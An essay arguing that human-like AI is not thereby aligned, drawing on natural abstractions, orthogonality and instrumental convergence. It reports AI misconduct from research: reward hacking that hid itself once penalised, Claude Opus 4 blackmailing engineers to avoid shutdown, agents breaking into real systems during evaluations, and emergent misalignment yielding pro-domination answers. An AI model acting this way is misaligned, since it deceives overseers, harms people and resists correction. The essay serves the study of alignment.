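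The purposes of brains and AI systems have not converged. Hunger makes sense for an animal that can starve, and guilt for one that depends on its companions, but a developer can choose rewards with no counterpart in any animal. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design with two subsystems. Even if he is right, one of them, the Steering Subsystem, could reward almost anything. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, suggests studying how brains interpret what people mean and not just what they say. That might help developers build better rewards, but they would still have to decide to use them.

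All three kinds of harness also fail when the learner gets the reward without achieving the intended result. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more on average than human players, even though it crashed, caught fire and never finished the race.

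These failures may become more common as a learner grows more capable. Many animals like sweet food, but only people learned enough chemistry to make saccharin. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a programmer rewards an AI for increasing a bank account's balance. The reward works well while the AI can do little except sell things, but it stops working once the AI can borrow the money or break into the bank's website. A reward that works on today's systems could therefore fail on stronger ones.

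Developers can repair a reward much faster than natural selection can change a taste, and they can watch for cheating as it happens. But the repair can make the cheating harder to detect. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that had learned to pass programming tests without properly doing the work, and sometimes wrote this in its reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

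## Why resemblance to humans does not establish alignment

The OpenAI model that learned to cheat without mentioning it behaved rather like a schoolchild who has found out that owning up leads to punishment. Nobody would call that resemblance reassuring. When people do take comfort from a human-like AI, they have a kinder resemblance in mind, and they are relying on an argument with several steps:

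1. The AI behaves as a decent person would.
2. It behaves this way because it has human concepts, including a concept of good.
3. Its concept of good agrees with ours even in situations that nobody has met before.
4. It pursues what it understands to be good.
5. It will continue to do so after further training, and as it becomes more capable and gains more power.

If all five steps hold, the AI is aligned. But if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only $0.8^5\approx33\%$. The argument's weakness is no evidence that an AI is misaligned, because an AI could be aligned even if the argument fails, for example if its developers had trained a very unfamiliar kind of mind to do what people want.

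Decent behaviour is the easiest item on the list to check. But developers select for it, so it is weak evidence of the processes that produce it, and nobody can test an assistant in every situation it will meet. The rest of the argument depends on what the AI understands and wants.

### Concepts that any mind might share

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer only needs to know how far the gear has turned. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that much of the world can be summarized this way, and that many kinds of mind will settle on the same summaries.

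*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information about a system that matters far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts. The third is that a wide variety of other minds will learn roughly the same ones.

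Physics gives the first claim some support. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, a slight uncertainty about their starting positions soon grows until we can't tell where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box stay the same, so only those few numbers are worth remembering. The essay also explains that this would matter for alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to define such things in terms of particles. If an AI already had these concepts, its developers could refer to them without defining them.

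Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two sets of observations. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

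Mediation requires that, once we know $\Lambda$, we learn nothing more about one set by seeing the other. Redundancy requires that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either set alone.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times, and we don't know its probability of landing heads. If the first 1,000 flips produce 700 heads, we will expect about 700 in the next 1,000. If we had already known that this probability was 70%, the first batch would not have changed our forecast for the second, so the coin's bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because we can typically estimate the bias to within about 1.5 percentage points from either batch alone.

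Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips, but Bob explains the flips with a latent that Alice has never heard of. His latent must also satisfy mediation, so it has to contain all the information that links the two batches. Alice's latent is the bias, which she can work out from either batch. The bias is therefore part of the information that links the batches, so Bob's latent must contain it too, at least approximately.

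Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent can give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use the complete first or second batch as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either batch, which is what redundancy requires.

They calculate how well the result holds when the conditions are only approximate. In their example, Carol notes whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Carol's note, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the note. Carol's note is not itself a natural latent, because it does not explain everything that links the batches. A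 coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time will nearly always give the same note.

This is a mathematical reason to expect some shared concepts, but it applies only where two minds make the same predictions and a natural latent exists. It also concerns what information a mind contains, not how the mind uses it. Bob could memorise all 1,000 flips without working out the bias, even though an observer could calculate it from his memory. Similarly, the frequency of a number in text can produce a pattern that a network has no simple way to use. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds that have limited memory or must cope with missing information to represent natural latents explicitly, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

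### A weaker hypothesis

*Abstractions are not Natural* takes the opposite view, that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. In May 2026, Jan Kulveit, who with Hadshar applied the biological idea of convergence to AI, proposed a position in between. According to his *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, different minds often arrive at the same abstractions because they face similar pressures and surroundings. Their abstractions may therefore differ if the design, the training or the strength of optimisation changes.

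Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Every mind has limited memory and computing power, so it has to compress what it learns. Kulveit estimates that describing an apple atom by atom would take about $10^{25}$ numbers, whereas its position, momentum and a few other facts are enough for most purposes. He expects almost any mind that models the physical world to treat apples as objects.

One commenter objects that the two hypotheses are two descriptions of the same thing. Wings, for example, evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit the ways of flying. The objection is fair for abstractions that depend only on the need to predict well and save memory. But the hypotheses differ when a shared abstraction also depends on having similar senses, a similar size or a particular network design.

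Another commenter doubts that the world determines which things are similar. A very dark red and a very dark blue are close together if we describe colours by their amounts of red, green and blue light, because both are nearly black, but they are far apart if we describe colours by hue. A defender of natural abstractions replies that the theory uses measures of information that do not depend on such choices. That answers the technical point but leaves open which description a given mind will use.

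### Whether good is a natural concept

Kulveit raises this mainly because of the concept of good. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, has led some people to believe that AI can learn a general and perhaps natural concept of good through training. If so, such an AI should still agree with people when it makes much larger decisions than it does today, and handing it those decisions would be less dangerous. Kulveit even sees a risk from people, who might retrain such an AI to serve their own narrower goals.

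If minds converge on the concept only from a narrow range of starting points, our version and the AI's may agree in nearly every case anyone has tried and still disagree in more extreme ones. A classifier that recognises ordinary apples can similarly label an altered one "toaster". Kulveit says he doesn't know whether convergence is this narrow.

An AI can agree with us in nearly every case and still be likely to choose a bad plan. Suppose that its concept of good matches ours on 99.9% of plans, but it scores the other 0.1% higher than any plan we would approve of. If it considers 10 plans and picks the one with the highest score, it has about a 1% chance of choosing a bad one. If it considers 10,000, the chance is above 99.99%, since $1-0.999^{10000}\approx0.99995$. Assuming that the bad plans always score highest is pessimistic, but sweeteners show how a search can find cases where a signal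 no longer serves its original purpose. A more capable AI can usually consider more plans, so the same small disagreement does more harm.

The two conditions for a natural latent suggest one way to study the question. Researchers could collect people's moral judgements about family life and about business. The concept of good would satisfy mediation if it explained everything the two collections have in common, and redundancy if either collection were enough to recover it. Redundancy would fail if a learner trained only on the judgements about family life formed a different concept from one trained only on the judgements about business. Even if both conditions held, the learned concept would include any prejudice common to both collections, because the learner would have found whatever explains people's judgements.

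Kulveit's readers disagree about whether the human concept of good is a natural abstraction. One, who is sympathetic to the idea of natural abstractions, guesses that it isn't, though it could still be natural for a mind that has to predict people. Another argues that moral instincts are adaptations of intelligent primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so human cultures converge on a concept of good but intelligent insects living in colonies might not. Someone else replies that instincts and concepts are separate, since few people are complete egoists or complete altruists but everyone understands both ideas.

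That reply helps explain how a language model could learn the concept from human writing without having a primate's instincts. It also shows that learning the concept would tell us little about how the model behaves.

The AI safety researcher known as davidad makes a much bolder claim in *Dialogue*, an unedited written exchange from 2026. He believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models learned a natural concept of good and stopped merely reflecting human values. He thinks the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly every human concept and correct the inconsistencies, and that a system that does this will also improve its moral concepts.

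The other speaker replies that neither people nor models have found any such concept. He says that models give contradictory answers about what is good depending on how the question is worded, and that human morality fails badly outside everyday experience. The two also disagree about specific cases. On embryo selection, davidad sharply distinguishes coercion from free choice, and shrinking the gene pool from enlarging it, while the other speaker thinks coercion matters more and doubts that the second distinction is well defined. These disagreements don't prove that no natural concept exists, since davidad says most people haven't grasped it, but they make it hard to check whether a model has.

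davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users. He also says that he regained confidence in the idea by talking to models about it, which is poor evidence, because a model's answers depend so much on who is asking. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* he puts the claim more cautiously. He thinks that current systems are probably "in the right basin", but he does not think they would already make flawless overseers. If so, the important thing to measure is how wide the basin is, and conversation with a model that is already inside it reveals very little about that.

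Byrnes gives a reason to expect that an AI that learned the concept of human flourishing from people's past judgements would have trouble with unfamiliar cases. A person who asks whether some strange future would count as flourishing can consult her own reactions to it. The AI may have no access to the reactions that produced the judgements it learned from, so it would have to extrapolate from those judgements, though its guess could still be good.

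### Knowing and wanting

Suppose that an AI does have exactly our concept of good. It might still not pursue it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The simplest mathematical description of a decision shows why this seems possible:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,U(s).$$

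The agent chooses the action $a^{*}$ that leads to the best results on average. $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ will lead to outcome $s$, and it reflects what the agent knows. $U(s)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. We can change either one without changing the other.

For example, imagine that a user shows an AI assistant a bad business plan. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Chance that the plan improves | Chance that the user gives a thumbs-up |
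|---|---|---|
| **Honest criticism** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Praise** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An assistant that values better plans will criticise this plan, while one that values thumbs-up ratings will praise it, even though both know everything in the table, including that criticism would help the user more. Similarly, if someone edited a brilliant chess program's code to choose the worst move for its own side, the program would become very good at losing.

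Real networks don't neatly separate knowledge from goals, so training that changes one may change the other. But natural abstractions would at most ensure that the AI had the right concept somewhere in its model of the world, which would not by itself make that concept the AI's goal. *Convergence of abstractions* makes this distinction. It proposes building an optimiser around a world model and aiming it at the model's representation of human values, but describes this plan as far from sufficient. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

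The orthogonality thesis is also easy to overstate, because it covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible but not how probable they are. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the thesis in the abstract but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligent systems descended from language models. The essay argues that such systems will likely carry the deep structure of human values, and that cooperation is the usual outcome in complex systems.

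The distinction between possible and likely is useful, but "almost certainly" goes well beyond the evidence. Human text contains the values of torturers as well as nurses, and a base model has to predict both. Cooperation also tends to last when each side needs the other or can punish it for cheating. An AI that no longer depended on anyone would have less reason to cooperate with people, unless it already cared about them.

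davidad's own history illustrates how uncertain this is. He once expected that a mind superhuman at everything would be superhuman at morality as well. After AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he decided that dangerous strategic ability might develop without any wisdom. Language models have since moved him part of the way back. AlphaGo and the language models do support different conclusions, and the most capable systems now combine prediction of human text with the kind of reward for success that trained AlphaGo.

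### Goals that most agents share

Some convergence would make AI both more human-like and more dangerous. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop some of the same drives, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips, it will fail if someone switches it off first, and more money and computing power would help it succeed. It could therefore seek survival and wealth without valuing either for its own sake.

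People also usually avoid death and find money useful, whatever else they want. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both chase fish, but this similarity does not make either of them less dangerous to the fish.

A simple calculation shows why so many different goals favour the same behaviour. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we pick its favourite of the ten outcomes at random, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, most possible goals make it best to keep options open.

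However, training doesn't pick goals at random, so the calculation has the same gap as the argument from the size of the space of possible minds. Developers can try to train an AI that prefers the tenth outcome. The argument also assumes an agent that pursues its goal consistently over time, and Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that evolution seldom favors such consistency because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. But companies are paying for AI agents that can carry out long projects, which require an agent to keep track of its goal.

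Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. The scenarios were fictional, and the result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have worked out that it could not pursue its goal once it was shut down, which would be instrumental convergence. Or it may have inherited the behavior from human writing, continuing the story as a human author would, since cornered characters in fiction often turn to blackmail. Blackmail would harm an engineer under either explanation.

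Some of the evidence comes from actual incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

An AI with human motives could be dangerous for ordinary human reasons. People lie, and some who were decent as subordinates have behaved terribly once nobody could remove them from office. Atrocities also depend on many people with normal social instincts who take part because they fear for their families or go along with their neighbours. A human-like AI would lack the outside pressures that help restrain people, so even a perfect resemblance to a typical person would not establish that it was safe.

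### How a narrow lesson can spread

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, shows that associations learned from human text can make alignment more fragile. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

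These rates come from a small set of open-ended questions chosen by the researchers, so they don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with other training is more informative. Neither training on secure code nor training to comply with harmful requests produced similar behaviour, and the model trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. Like the results from the version in which users asked for flawed code, these results suggest that the apparent intent behind an answer matters more than its content.

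The team got a similar result by training on number sequences. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, and its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. It gave misaligned answers too, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

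The number 666 is sinister only to someone who knows a particular human tradition, so inheritance is a natural explanation, though it may not be the only one. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's misalignment from number sequences even after researchers remove the numbers with bad associations, provided both models started from the same base. Some of the effect could therefore come from patterns that mean nothing to people.

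The evidence from inside the models fits inheritance better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) links emergent misalignment to a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which is also active when users try to change the Assistant's character to get past its safety training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the Assistant's identity. Turning up single features in well-behaved models made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. Turning features down in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

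Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In this respect the models may resemble fictional characters more than real people. A real programmer who writes careless code doesn't usually start praising dictators, but a villain in a story is often bad in every way.

The effect does not require post-training. Betley and colleagues also trained a base model on insecure code, and when they framed their questions as a programming task, it gave misaligned answers even more often than the post-trained version did. They advise caution about the exact rates, because some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment, for example code that makes a web page display "join my cult". It would also be hard to prevent the problem by stopping training early, because misalignment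 grew while the model was still improving at the coding task.

Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. Most of this data came at least partly from other models. When one team used real human mistakes, the model became misaligned but also incoherent. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a further objection from Minder and colleagues, who consider narrow training data an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. The rates in a real product could therefore be much lower. The experiments still give reason to doubt that good conduct will survive further training, because an assistant that had behaved well changed its apparent character after a few thousand examples about something else.

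### What a likeness is good for

Resemblance to humans can make AI easier to understand, so it would be wrong to conclude that developers should make AI as unlike people as they can. We tend to use ourselves as a model for other minds, which works better when those minds resemble ours. Thinking of an assistant as a character also helps to make sense of emergent misalignment.

Human data also gives a model moral concepts that developers can use. A language model is trained on text in which millions of people make promises, break them and apologise, whereas a system trained only on molecules would have no concept of a promise, so nobody could ask it to keep one. The experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that the associations that spread bad behaviour can also spread good behaviour. If developers can find a model's representation of honesty and make the model's choices depend on it, they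 will be able to use a great deal of moral knowledge that no one could have written down.

These advantages depend on which parts of the AI are human-like. Our intuitions about it will often be right if the likeness extends to whatever determines its goals, but they will give us false confidence if only its manner and concepts are human-like. People may confide in a machine that sounds like a friend, whereas they would probably be careful around one that seemed completely strange.

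### A dilemma about human-like AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI as capable as a person would cause serious problems whether or not it was human-like. Human-like here means sharing most of the deep processes that make people capable, rather than traits such as getting angry, being slow at arithmetic or enjoying a walk on the beach. Nobody yet understands most of these processes.

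If an AI does resemble a human mind, Benson-Tilsen expects it to improve very fast because, unlike a human, it could add more cortex and copy itself. He imagines a mind that could call up every relevant thought anyone has ever had as easily as its own, and he imagines copying the most productive habits of thought instantly to ten thousand minds. People may live to see the results of only a few of their choices between large research programmes, but a mind that didn't age could keep learning from them.

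If the AI does not share these processes, Benson-Tilsen expects it to be hard to align because it will be hard to understand. A coffee cup means much the same to two people, so each can understand what the other does with it. With an alien mind, we would have to rely on regularities in its behavior. Those regularities may not hold when the mind applies its abilities in new ways, which any powerful mind is likely to do.

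He acknowledges that minds differ in many ways and that a real AI may be a mixture. Current evidence suggests a mixture of human-like concepts, partly human-like characters and some methods of calculation that aren't taught in schools. A mixture might avoid both problems, but it could also combine them if an AI were similar enough to us to improve quickly and still different enough to mislead us.

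Each half of the argument also has a weakness. Fast progress leaves people less time to find and correct mistakes, which matters a great deal if the AI has bad goals but much less if it has good ones, so speed alone isn't misalignment. People can also understand unfamiliar minds by means other than empathy. Benson-Tilsen thinks an explicit understanding of an alien mind would be very hard to achieve, but researchers reached one of Claude's unfamiliar way of adding by tracing it. However, two-digit addition is a tiny part of what such a mind does, and the tracing often fails.

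Benson-Tilsen allows for exceptions. An AI might follow rules for negotiation, proof or law that constrain its behaviour regardless of what produces that behaviour, or it might be safe to use even though nobody fully understood it. Establishing either would require evidence about the AI's conduct and goals, which resemblance to humans would not provide.

### Evidence that bears on alignment directly

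Behavior is useful evidence of alignment only if it is much more likely from an aligned AI than from a misaligned one. Friendly conversation doesn't qualify, because a misaligned AI that wanted people to trust it would be friendly too. Tests are more informative when helping people and pursuing some other likely goal require different actions, and when the AI has no sign that anyone is testing it.

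The blackmail experiments are a partial example. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in them, compared with an earlier rate of 96%. But Anthropic had been working on that problem, and later models could have learned about the experiment from the wide discussion of it online. In a more technical account, Anthropic says it was not clear at first what had caused the failures, or which remedies would work beyond the scenarios it had caught. Results from new scenarios that played no part in training are therefore much better evidence than a perfect score on the old ones, especially if the model can't tell the new scenarios from real work, since a model that recognises a test can behave well for that reason alone.

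Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a model's internal representation of a concept, such as harm to a user, and see whether its choices change. The experiments on persona features show that this is feasible. A change in the model's choices would be evidence that it acts on the concept, which representational similarity alone cannot provide. The direction of the change would still matter, because a manipulator also pays attention to what hurts people.

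To find out how wide the basin is, researchers could test a model's concept of good by having the model search through thousands of plans for the ones it rates highest. They could then compare its ratings with those of people who have studied the plans carefully. If agreement fell as the search grew longer, the concept would be failing in the way Kulveit fears. Researchers could repeat the test after each stage of reinforcement learning, when the model's goals are most likely to have shifted. The method is limited because people can't reliably judge plans they don't understand.

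All of these methods need to be tested on models whose goals are already known. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.
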